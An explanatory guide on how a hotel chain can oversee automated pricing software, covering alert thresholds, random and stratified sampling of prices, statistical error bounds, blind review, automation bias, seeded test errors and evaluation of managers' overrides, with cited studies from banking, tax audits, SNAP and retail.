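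*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, an experiment by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, suggests that how fast messages arrive can matter more than the share of false alarms. Forty-five volunteers picked out target messages from a scrolling list, and they did worse when messages arrived every second than every four or eight seconds. Whether 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets made no significant difference. Each combination had only five volunteers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also couldn't show how months of false alarms affect someone's trust.

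Stanton and colleagues also warn that removing alarms can remove useful information. They cite a study in which a new display suppressed 80% of alarms, yet operators took longer to bring the situation under control. HSE's page recommends that every alarm have a defined response. If an analyst can do nothing about a flag, one solution is to move it from the queue to a report that people can consult when they need it.

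### Where to set the threshold

Fewer flags give analysts more time for each one, but more mistakes go unreviewed. Suppose the example chain replaces its 2% flag with a stricter one that has 60% recall and marks 0.3% of correct changes. The stricter flag produces about 94 true flags and 470 false ones, for a precision of 17%. The analysts have 16 minutes for each flag instead of less than three.

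The number of mistakes analysts correct depends on the flag's recall and their own attention. If hurried analysts corrected half of the 140 mistakes the old flag caught, they fixed 70. With the stricter flag, they must correct 75% of the mistakes they see to match that, and at 90% they fix 84. But 62 wrong prices a day now go unflagged, compared with 16 before. The chain may not notice the increase, since those prices never appear in its review records.

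To judge a threshold, the chain should look at cases just below it, because average precision is a poor guide to the value of the next flag. U.S. Bank capped its alerts to suit a staff of 25 to 30 investigators, then had investigators review samples from just below the caps. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in the past year had led to suspicious activity reports. The figure for all alerts was about 4% among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, so U.S. Bank's thresholds were clearly far too strict.

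Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps, which, according to FinCEN, let it employ fewer people. The bank later reviewed parts of the period and filed 1,528 late reports because alerts had been suppressed. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million for these and other failings.

Matching the number of alerts to the available staff is sometimes reasonable. *After the Breach* (2024) describes Hopper, a security system that takes an analyst's time budget and ranks suspicious logins to fit it. The example chain must do something similar, because it can't review 8,000 flags a day. Unlike a bank, which is legally required to report suspicious payments, a hotel chain can choose to tolerate cheap mistakes. But if tests of cases below the threshold keep finding expensive ones, it should add reviewers, improve the flags or further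 limit what the software may do alone.

### What to do with unread flags

With the 5% flag, the example chain would leave about 3,400 flags unread every day. The system should drop a flag if a new price has replaced the flagged one and doesn't look wrong. It should rank the remaining flags together with the next day's, since reviewers who started with the oldest would spend time on dates whose rooms have already sold.

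The system should record unread flags separately, as it should expired approval requests. Besides setting caps, U.S. Bank left alerts unexamined. In one review of wire transfers from June 2013, more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

Managers should also see how much money the unread flags might lose. If each has an expected loss of €2, one more analyst reviewing 180 a day could prevent up to €360 in daily losses, and would cost €270 a day at the earlier rate of €1.50 for two minutes. The chain should set aside a few reviews for flags near the bottom of the queue, because otherwise it can't tell whether the ranking put them in the right place.

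## Sample the decisions that no flag has marked

About 152,700 of the example chain's 156,000 daily price changes trigger no flag, so no analyst sees them. Analysts who review only flagged prices can measure precision, the share of flagged prices that were wrong. They can't measure recall, the share of all wrong prices that were flagged, because they never see the mistakes that the flags missed, including any caused by faults that nobody foresaw.

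A random sample can find such a fault because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what looks wrong. If every price has a known probability of selection, reviewers can also use the errors in the sample to estimate how many there are across the whole chain. U.S. Bank's tests just below its alert caps could show that the caps were too strict, but they couldn't reveal the kinds of suspicious payment that its rules didn't look for.

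The chain should draw the sample from all 1,095,000 live prices. If it draws only from the day's changes, it leaves out about 939,000 prices that stayed the same, including the €180 room on the night of the concert.

Taking every kth item from a list is a common way to draw a sample, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a repeating pattern. The example chain would take every 2,190th price to get a sample of 500, and each hotel has exactly 2,190 prices. If the list were sorted by hotel, date and room type, the sample would contain the same room type on the same date at all 500 hotels. Shuffling the list first avoids this.

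### How many clean reviews it takes

If a share p of all prices is wrong, the chance that n random reviews find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean reviews, the error rate could still be 1%, or 10,950 wrong prices.

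| Clean reviews | 95% upper limit | Wrong prices this allows | Time for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,950 | 24 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,095 | 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 110 | nearly 7 days |

Proving that errors are very rare therefore takes a lot of analysts' time. The 30,000 reviews would occupy all 25 analysts for nearly seven working days, leaving no time for flags. If they found one error, the upper limit would rise to about 0.016%, and they would need about 47,000 reviews in total to bring it back to 0.01%.

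The size of the chain hardly affects these limits. After 300 clean reviews, the limit on the error rate is 1% whether the chain has 100,000 prices or a million. But the rule assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to 1.25%, or about 13,700 prices.

Reviewing the prices of all six room types for a night together saves time, but if most errors come from the forecast those prices share, 600 prices from 100 nights give little more information than 100 independently sampled prices.

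### Estimate what the flags miss

The earlier examples assumed that the chain's flag catches 90% of wrong changes, or about 140 a day. A sample of unflagged changes can test that assumption. If analysts review 500 of them and find one error, that suggests an error rate of 0.2% among unflagged changes, or about 305 missed errors a day. The flag's recall would then be 140 / (140 + 305), or about 31%.

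But a single error is weak evidence. The exact 95% interval for one error in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, which means between 8 and 1,700 missed errors a day and recall between 8% and 95%. The result is still a reason to worry, because if recall were 90%, a sample of 500 would contain an error only about one time in 20.

Lawyers face the same difficulty when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise vendors who imply that a sample of 385 documents measures recall to within five percentage points. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in it, which may be very few. They say that even 2,400 documents give a coarse estimate, which can identify a major failure but can't guarantee success.

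The example chain can get a better estimate by repeating the sample every day. Flagged changes take up about 3,260 of the team's 4,500 daily reviews, so there is room for 500 more, although this raises utilisation from 72% to 84%. After 60 days, the team will have reviewed 30,000 unflagged changes. If the flags had 90% recall, it should have found about three errors. If it found 60 instead, the range for recall would narrow to between 26% and 38%. This is an average over two months, so it is of little use for judging a flag that someone rewrote halfway through.

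Reviewers shouldn't know which prices come from the sample. An analyst who knows a price triggered no flag may assume it is fine. Grossman and Cormack warn that when reviewers can guess the earlier verdict, there is no limit to how wrong the estimate can be. The system can put sampled prices in the ordinary queue without a label, as it can with seeded errors, which are known mistakes inserted to test reviewers. It must reserve places for the sampled prices, because reviewers wouldn't reach most of them in a queue ranked by expected loss.

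The overlap between different flags offers a cheaper check. Suppose the chain has three flags, which together catch 140 wrong prices. One flag alone catches 90 of these, exactly two catch 30, and all three catch 20. An estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987 puts the number that all the flags missed at

(caught once)² / (2 × caught twice)

which here is 90² / 60, or 135. If most errors trigger only one flag, many others probably trigger none. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this idea to document searches, to tell reviewers when they have found enough. It worked well in simulations. For prices, the weakness is that flags may share a blind spot. If none of them uses event listings, the concert price never enters the count, and the estimate will be too low. A random sample doesn't have this problem.

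### Sample some groups more heavily

A simple random sample of 600 live prices would include only about 11 of the chain's 20,000 prices for peak dates, when mistakes cost most. Stratified sampling divides the prices into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. For example, the chain could review 400 peak-date prices and 200 of the rest.

| Group | Prices | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
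|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dates | 20,000 | 400 | 8 | 400 |
| All other dates | 1,075,000 | 200 | 1 | 5,375 |
| Total | 1,095,000 | 600 | 9 | 5,775 |

The estimated error rate is 5,775 / 1,095,000, or 0.53%. Dividing the nine errors by the 600 reviews would give 1.5%, almost three times as much, because two-thirds of the sample came from a small group with a high error rate.

The estimate corrects for this by counting each reviewed price as all the prices it represents. A peak-date price had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so it counts for 50. Each of the others counts for 5,375. The total is 8 × 50 + 1 × 5,375. This method works for any design in which every price has a known chance of selection above zero, so the system must record that chance when it draws the sample.

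The large weight also means that a single error can change the estimated total a lot. Without the one error found outside the peak dates, the estimate would have been 400 errors, and with two such errors it would have been 11,150. To estimate the total number of errors, the chain should have reviewed about 20 peak-date prices and 580 others, because the best sample size for each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Reviewing 400 peak-date prices makes sense if the chain mainly wants to know about those dates.

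The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits returns that look suspicious to collect unpaid tax, and separately audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the agency uses only the random audits to estimate how much individuals underreport their income. The auditors' adjustments must be weighted for their average to describe all US taxpayers rather than only the returns in the sample.

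The random audits also reveal new kinds of underreporting and supply the data for the model that selects suspicious returns. If the IRS trained that model only on returns it already suspected, the model would learn little about the rest. A hotel chain can likewise use its random sample to improve its flags.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate it across all taxpayers. Their method groups returns by predicted risk and draws more from the riskier groups, while giving every return some chance of selection. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. On past IRS data, it found about as much unpaid tax as methods that selected the returns with the largest expected amounts, and its estimate for all taxpayers was unbiased, though more variable. Auditing only the most suspicious returns and using a model to estimate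 the rest produced substantial bias, which even a little random selection greatly reduced. A hotel chain only has to pay for its analysts' time, whereas the IRS has to weigh the burden that random audits put on honest taxpayers.

### Sample by the money at stake

Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives each unit of money the same chance of selection. An invoice for $10,000 is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one for $100.

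Suppose the example chain expects its live prices to bring in €2 billion, and it wants to review 400 of them. It lines up all the expected revenue, picks a random starting point and selects every five-millionth euro. The analyst reviews the price that each selected euro comes from. A price that should bring in €10,400 has about a 0.2% chance of selection, and one that should bring in €520 has about a 0.01% chance.

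The analyst records each error as a share of the revenue. If four of the 400 prices are wrong by 10% and the rest are right, the average error is 0.1%, and the chain estimates a total error of €2 million across all its prices. Because most items in such a sample have no error, the usual bell-curve formula can give a range that is too narrow, so auditors often use more cautious limits.

Monetary-unit sampling has a serious weakness for a hotel, because it works best at catching amounts that are too high. If the chain calculates the money at stake from the listed price, a €300 suite listed at €30 has only a tenth of its proper chance of selection, and a room listed at zero has none. The chain can avoid this by using the room's usual price and usual bookings. It should still sample some prices regardless of the money at stake, because expected revenue will also be too low if the demand forecast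 omits an event.

### How the US checks food assistance payments

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food, uses random sampling on a large scale. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires every state to draw a random sample each month from a list of the households that received benefits. A state with at least 60,000 such households must review 2,400 cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to dispute the result because the sample was small. Reviewers can't replace a difficult case with an easier one.

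For a hotel chain, that last rule means reviewing every sampled price, even if the software has already replaced it. The system should save the forecast, bookings and competitors' prices as they stood when it set each price, so the analyst can judge that price later.

The federal government then checks the states' work. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* sets a target of 400 repeat reviews for a large state and lets an arbitrator settle disagreements. The Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, uses a regression to combine the two sets of results, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. A chain could use a simpler version. If a senior analyst finds six errors in a random batch of sampled prices where the first reviewers found four, the chain can raise the first reviewers' overall error estimate by half.

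USDA (2026) reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined. The rate is a share of money, not of households. It excludes errors smaller than the current threshold of $58, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026). It also excludes wrongful refusals of households that qualify, which states check in a separate sample. A chain that samples only price changes has a similar gap, because it never checks decisions to leave a price alone.

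Bauer and Schanzenbach report that in the 2023 fiscal year, reviewers examined 45,467 cases from 22.2 million households. They estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 per case. Reviewers interview the household again and spend more time on each case than the office that set the benefit did.

Even so, the results for individual states are imprecise. A typical state's 95% interval spans about 4.4 percentage points, and Alaska's spans about 15. From October 2027, a state may have to pay 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefits depending on its error rate, and the error-rate bands for 5% and 10% are each only two points wide. Using 2023 figures, Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that California could owe nothing or more than $2 billion depending only on which cases were sampled. They oppose the policy, but the margins of error come from USDA reports.

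A hotel chain would make the same mistake if it ranked its hotels using a small sample. The example chain's 500 daily reviews amount to about 30 per hotel per month. At an error rate of 1%, most hotels would show no errors in a given month, and the hotels ranked worst would mostly be there by chance.

Large penalties also give people a reason to influence the reviews. The USDA's inspector general found that states had used outside consultants and error review committees to reduce the errors that their reviewers reported. The people who judge a hotel chain's sample should therefore not have bonuses that depend on the result.

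### A small random sample or many ordinary checks

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, and the European Commission have long disagreed about how much spending breaks the rules. The auditors take a random sample of around 800 transactions, while the Commission bases its own estimate on "hundreds of thousands of controls" by EU and national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other*.

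The European Court of Auditors' *2024 EU audit in brief* estimates that 3.6% of the €167.9 billion it examined was in error, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 4.6%. The Commission published comparable estimates for three spending areas, and in two of them its estimate was below the lower end of the auditors' interval.

More checks make an estimate more precise, but they don't help if they keep missing the same mistakes. The auditors say the Commission's figure is probably too low, partly because of weaknesses in the systems that produce it. They add that the two institutions have different roles and that their figures aren't directly comparable. A hotel chain could likewise review a million flagged prices a year and learn less about its overall error rate than it would from a careful random sample of a few thousand.

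A sample of this size is less useful for tracking small changes. The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* reports that the estimate rose to 3.8% for 2025. The uncertainty is about one percentage point either way, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

### What counts as a wrong price

SNAP reviewers can compare a payment with the correct amount. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, an association of American human services agencies, explains that federal rules and the household's circumstances determine that amount. No rule determines the right price for a hotel room, and past bookings don't reveal it.

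Some prices are clearly wrong, such as a lower price for a suite than for a standard room, or a price in the wrong currency. For other prices, the chain has to define an error before it draws the sample. It can show an analyst the data without the software's price and ask for a range of acceptable prices. If the analyst writes €230 to €280 and the software set €180, the price counts as wrong.

The error rate depends largely on how far a price can be from the ideal one before it counts as wrong. Suppose the differences between the software's prices and the ideal ones follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8%. Then 21% of the prices are wrong if the chain allows a 10% difference, but only 1.2% are if it allows 20%. The chain can compare this month's rate with last month's only if it uses the same limit for both.

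Analysts will also disagree with each other. Grossman and Cormack report that if one expert reviewed a whole collection of legal documents and a second expert judged the result, both recall and precision would be only about 65%. A majority vote of three experts might raise them to about 75%. The chain can have two analysts independently judge some of the sampled prices to learn how much of its measured error rate comes from disagreement between analysts. Two analysts who agree can still both be wrong, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

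Waiting until the guests have stayed gives the chain more information, but the chain can then mistake bad luck for bad pricing. A storm may leave a hotel half empty at a price that was sensible when the software set it, and such a price may need no correction. A useful record therefore separates prices that were wrong given the software's data from prices that were wrong given what the hotel's staff knew. The first kind requires a repair to the software, while the second, which includes the concert price, requires a way to get local news into the forecast.

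To find out whether a whole method of pricing works, the chain can run a holdout test. It randomly chooses some hotels to keep the old method while the others use the new one, and then compares their revenue. The approximate number of hotel-nights needed in each group is

n = 16 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of nightly revenue and d is the difference that the chain wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If nightly revenue has an average of €10,000 and a standard deviation of €4,000, detecting a 2% difference takes 6,400 hotel-nights in each group. The example chain has that many in 26 days. In practice the test should run longer, because successive nights at the same hotel tend to resemble each other. Hotels in the same city should also be in the same group, or a price cut at one may simply take guests from another.

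A holdout can test the analysts' judgement too. When they decide that sampled prices are wrong, the system can apply a random half of their corrections and leave the other prices alone. If the corrected prices don't earn more than the uncorrected ones over several months, the analysts may be counting good prices as errors. The chain should correct every obvious mistake, such as a €300 suite priced at €30, and leave these out of the test.

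## Review flagged cases and test the reviewers

An analyst has about two minutes to decide whether a flagged or sampled price is right. How well the analyst decides depends on what they see and in what order. The chain can improve these decisions only by checking afterwards whether the analyst or the software was right.

### The steps of a review

The analyst needs the forecast, the bookings and the other evidence on one screen. One large airline, which controls ticket offers on more than 6,000 departures a day, used to split this material between two teams. One team adjusted the demand forecasts, and the other adjusted the settings that decide which fares are on sale. The second team couldn't see the forecasts in detail, so when the fares on a flight looked odd, it had to ask the forecasters whether the forecast was the cause. The airline has since given both teams access to forecasts and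 settings.

Where time allows, the screen should hide the software's price until the analyst has written down a price or a range, because an analyst who sees €180 first will tend to look for reasons why €180 is fair. It should also hide the reason for the flag, since "price up 44%" would reveal the answer.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes and tests software, uses a formula that shows why this matters. Let b be the chance that the software gets a given case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake in that case. The share of all cases in which a mistake gets past both is

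E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose 10% of a chain's prices are for unusual dates. The software gets 10% of those wrong and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 1%. A reviewer would miss 65% of mistakes on unusual dates and 15% on ordinary ones, or 20% on average. After review, 0.65% of prices are still wrong, because all the software's mistakes fall on the dates that the reviewer also finds hard. Multiplying the two averages would give only 0.2%. Ghanem points out that people who read the software's output before forming a view are no longer independent of it, and this is likely to raise the covariance between their errors and the software's.

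Blind reviews take longer. If each took four minutes instead of two, the example chain's 3,760 daily reviews of flagged and sampled prices would need 15,040 minutes, and the team has 9,000. Even an extra half-minute per review would exceed that limit. Making one review in twenty blind raises the team's utilisation only from 84% to 88%. The system should pick those cases at random from both flagged and sampled prices, or analysts will learn to recognise the sample. Rare and expensive decisions, such as a resort's summer prices, should always be reviewed blind.

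The analyst should then consider what relevant information they have that the software lacks. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, advises changing a forecast only when the model lacks important information. It warns against correcting for a pattern that the model seems to have missed, because people see patterns in random variation. A newly announced concert is a good reason to intervene, unlike a feeling that Saturdays have been strong lately.

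People find such explanations easily. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) retell a story from December 2003, when Bloomberg News attributed a rise in US Treasury prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein. Half an hour later prices fell, and Bloomberg attributed the fall to the capture too. An analyst with real news should still check whether the software already has it. If the event feed includes the concert and the forecast has already risen, raising it again counts the same fans twice.

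Managers' overrides also change the demand signals that a pricing algorithm uses to update its recommendations, according to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper that one of its experts co-wrote. If an analyst cuts Saturday's price from €180 to €120 and the hotel fills up, software that doesn't account for the cut may overestimate demand.

Some managers try to steer this learning. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making*, found that hotel managers often base overrides on a fixed reference point, mainly because they believe the system can learn from the changes. In their example, a manager adjusts the input data by trial and error until the system produces the expected price. Adjusting the data this way can leave a forecast in the system that nobody believes, and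 it also changes the other prices that depend on that forecast.

### Record the reason and check the result

Universiteit Leiden's *Hotel room rates* (2019), an article on Koupriouchina's thesis, recommends that managers log their reasons for overrides in the system, especially for large or frequent ones. Vendors could then report which kinds of override improved the forecast. Few companies seem to log reasons well. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

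A useful entry gives the old and new figures, the reason, the expected effect and an end date. Someone can later check an entry such as "concert at the arena, 40 extra requests, this Saturday only", but not "market feels strong".

According to OTexts, requiring people to document and justify changes helps prevent unnecessary ones. The extra work may also deter analysts from making changes that are needed. If an override requires a written paragraph and an approval takes one click, a busy analyst will approve. The chain can reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason on a random share of approvals.

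After the guests have stayed, the system should compare the original forecast, the adjusted forecast and the number of rooms sold. Suppose the software forecast 60 rooms, the analyst raised it to 75 and the hotel sold 70. The adjustment cut the error from ten rooms to five. If the hotel had sold 58, any upward adjustment would have made the forecast worse.

Who appears to be right can depend on the accuracy measure. For her thesis, Koupriouchina applied 17 measures to more than 2,000 forecasts from a five-star Dutch hotel and got contradictory results. The invented example below shows how this happens.

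| | Rooms sold | Software's forecast | Analyst's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Saturday | 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Average error in rooms | | 11 | 7.5 |
| Average percentage error | | 15% | 27.5% |

The analyst has the smaller error when it is measured in rooms, but the software has the smaller percentage error. Errors in rooms are usually more relevant to a hotel's revenue, because an error of five rooms on a quiet Monday matters less than an error of ten on a Saturday. The chain should choose the measure before it sees the results.

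Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to revenue. A higher forecast leads the software to raise the price, which discourages some bookings, so a sound adjustment can look too high afterwards. A test that applies a randomly chosen half of the analysts' corrections avoids this problem.

### When managers improve on the software

Hotel managers override more than 40% of their systems' recommendations, according to *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2025), slides for a hotel industry class. But *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), from HSMAI, a trade association for hotel sales and marketing, reports that an objective measure of whether overrides succeed remains largely undeveloped.

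The best evidence on hotels therefore concerns forecasts rather than revenue. *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts* (Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz, 2023) analysed 20,081,973 forecasts from 1,752 hotels, made at seven intervals before the stay. More frequent overrides were associated with better accuracy for group bookings and during special events, but with worse accuracy for individual bookings.

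The difference makes sense because a group booking, typically ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement, depends on a few organisers, and the hotel's sales staff may know that one of them is about to cancel. Individual bookings come from many people who decide separately, which suits a statistical model. But the data don't prove that overrides caused the worse forecasts for individual guests. Managers may intervene most on dates when demand is already unusual, and forecasts for those dates would be poor anyway.

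For her thesis, Koupriouchina also examined 228,649 recorded adjustments at the same 1,752 hotels. Accuracy improved more when adjustments were larger, were made closer to arrival, or applied to group business. The effect of size is partly arithmetic, since moving a forecast by one room can't improve it by more than one room. The effect of adjustments also differed from hotel to hotel, so a chain shouldn't apply these averages to every manager.

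In supply-chain companies, the size of an adjustment had a similar effect, and its direction had a striking one. Fildes and Goodwin studied more than 60,000 forecasts at a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, forecasters adjusted 75% of the software's figures. Small adjustments achieved little and sometimes did harm, while large ones tended to help. The researchers suggest that people make large changes only for a good reason, because senior managers will notice if those changes go wrong.

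Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. At the companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. All adjustments together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) attribute the pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

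Tourism forecasters have shown the same bias. OTexts describes an Australian committee whose experts adjusted the model's forecasts by consensus in two rounds. The published forecasts of domestic tourism remained too optimistic. In a hotel, optimism about demand leads to prices that are too high, so a chain should check upward changes for ordinary dates most closely.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65% because the forecasters had misunderstood the task. They were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, rather than how much customers would probably buy. A hotel manager who lowers a forecast to make sure the rooms fill is doing something similar. Wanting to avoid empty rooms may be reasonable, but that goal belongs in the pricing rules, where others can see it.

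### Block overrides or direct them

Randomised experiments are better than past records for finding out whether overrides improve results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied an American car-parts retailer whose software recommended slow-selling products to remove from the shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' decisions, while a random selection of others followed the software.

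The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little history for those products, and the buyers could ask suppliers how well the products were selling to car dealers, who handle repairs while a car is under warranty. Most products were older, so the losses on them outweighed the gains.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Zalando's software sets a separate discount for each country, and managers can override it with a deeper discount that applies everywhere. The researchers used the company's own forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price, and ranked the overrides by how the two compared.

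The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in the lower half of this ranking. Over 15 days, blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profits were small to begin with, and one half of the products would have made a loss on average.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked every override for 13 days. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half had no significant effect.

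The totals alone could support blocking nearly all overrides. The car-parts retailer would have earned more that way, and the estimates for the nine European hotels, where managers mostly copied the software when they acted at all, also favoured delegating to it. Kesavan and Kushwaha's results and Zalando's suggest keeping the overrides that are likely to help and blocking the rest. The choice between these policies depends largely on whether a company can recognise a good override in advance.

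Zalando's ranking did so reasonably well, but a hotel chain that copied it would block some good overrides, because a filter based on the software's forecast can't account for information missing from that forecast. Suppose an analyst hears about the concert and raises the price of 40 rooms from €180 to €260. The software's forecast doesn't include the concert, so it might predict that only 15 rooms will sell at that price, bringing in €3,900 instead of €7,200. The ranking would put this override near the bottom and block it, although all 40 rooms would sell at the higher price and bring in €10,400.

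Zalando's managers often discount products to clear excess stock, but the two-week trial was too short to show what unsold clothes cost at the end of a season. Three of the four researchers worked for the company, though they reported some results that favoured each side. A trial in ordinary weeks also provides little evidence about emergencies. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet report that Air New Zealand's software raised regional fares from around $100 to about $534 during the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting. The right to stop such prices is worth keeping even if most overrides lose money.

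The evidence favours guiding when staff override forecasts rather than banning overrides. A hotel chain could let staff change forecasts for groups, events and newly opened hotels if they give a reason that someone can check. For individual bookings on ordinary dates, it could reject small changes automatically and ask for specific new information before accepting a large one. George Mason University describes a similar split for the car-parts retailer, where buyers would choose the products and the software would decide which stores should stock them.

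### Why attentive people miss rare errors

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong answers from software and to overlook problems because the software raised no alarm. In the German mammography study, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations the AI tagged as normal, and may have missed some cancers as a result.

The tag was nearly always right, so reading quickly rarely did harm, which makes the habit hard to notice and break. People can also become more confident as their work gets worse. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

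Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. If the example chain's 25 analysts share 500 sampled prices a day and 0.2% of them are wrong, each analyst sees one wrong price every 25 working days on average. After 499 correct prices, an analyst can reasonably expect the next one to be correct too. Analysts also get no feedback when they miss an error, because approving a wrong price feels the same as approving a correct one.

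Long sessions probably make this worse. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers in forecast meetings change fewer figures as the meeting goes on. This evidence is anecdotal, but reviewing the highest-stakes cases first and breaking up long sessions take little effort.

Distrusting the system can do as much damage as trusting it too much. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet found that hotels performed worse when managers were overconfident, meaning they believed they knew better than the system. This overconfidence was common mainly because managers couldn't see how the system worked and didn't trust it. The same analyst may overrule the software at a familiar hotel and approve everything at an unfamiliar one, so a hotel chain has to test for both failings.

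### Seed errors in the queue

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they catch. The system can create a test case by copying a real one and changing one detail, such as the currency, the demand forecast or a competitor's price. The copy must never reach the booking channels, whatever the analyst decides, and the system must exclude it from the chain's error estimates and the pricing software's training data.

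Giving each analyst one seeded error per day takes 50 of the example chain's 9,000 minutes. Individual results accumulate slowly. If an analyst catches 8 out of 10, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 97%. After ten working weeks, 40 catches out of 50 still give an interval of 66% to 90%. The whole team sees 500 seeded errors in 20 days, and catching 400 gives an interval of 76% to 83%. The chain can therefore spot a decline across the team within about a month, but it shouldn't rank analysts on a few weeks' results.

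The chain can replace the assumed 80% catch rate in its rule for prior approval with the team's measured rate. If the analysts catch only 40%, approval saves half as much as the chain expected.

Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. A suite at €30 is easy to spot, while the software's real mistakes may fall on the dates that people also find difficult. Ghanem proposes a ratio that reveals this:

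ρ = miss rate on the software's own errors / miss rate on seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer does equally well on real and seeded errors. In the earlier example, where the software's mistakes all fall on unusual dates, the reviewer misses 65% of them but only 20% of errors seeded evenly across all dates, so ρ is 3.25. To estimate the miss rate for the software's own mistakes, a second analyst has to review a random selection of the cases the first one handled, without seeing the first verdict. Ghanem devised the measure for software security and presents the paper's central claims as hypotheses that still need testing, but the calculation works for any kind of review.

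If the ratio is well above 1, the chain should make its seeded errors more like the real ones, for example by drawing on the file of past faults. The seeded errors should include prices that look normal, such as €180 on the concert night, with the event listing on the screen so that an analyst who reads it can catch the error.

Analysts should know that the system plants errors in some of the cases they review, but not which ones. Secret tests would damage trust once analysts discovered them, and knowing about the tests gives analysts a reason to keep looking. Telling them immediately when they miss a planted error gives them feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks.

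### Compare overrides with errors

A reviewer who rejects every price will catch every seeded error, so the chain also needs to count how often reviewers change correct prices. Suppose three analysts each review 1,000 flagged prices, of which 43 are wrong.

| Analyst | Prices changed | Override rate | Wrong prices caught | Right prices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 | 4.5% | 39 | 6 |
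| Ben | 45 | 4.5% | 2 | 43 |
| Carla | 400 | 40% | 39 | 361 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Ben's choices of which prices to override are no better than random. Carla catches as many mistakes as Anna but does far more damage. A manager who saw only the override rates would judge Anna and Ben equally good, and might praise Carla for her vigilance.

The chain can interpret the override rate once it knows the error rate among the same cases. If o is the override rate and e is the error rate, reviewers can have caught at most o / e of the errors. A team that changes 1% of flagged prices when 4.3% are wrong has caught at most 23% of the wrong prices. When o is larger than e, at least 1 − e / o of the overrides changed a price that was right. For Carla, that minimum is 89%, close to the actual share of 90%. Nobody can tell from the hotel industry's override rate of more than 40%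 whether managers intervene too much until someone measures how often the recommendations are wrong.

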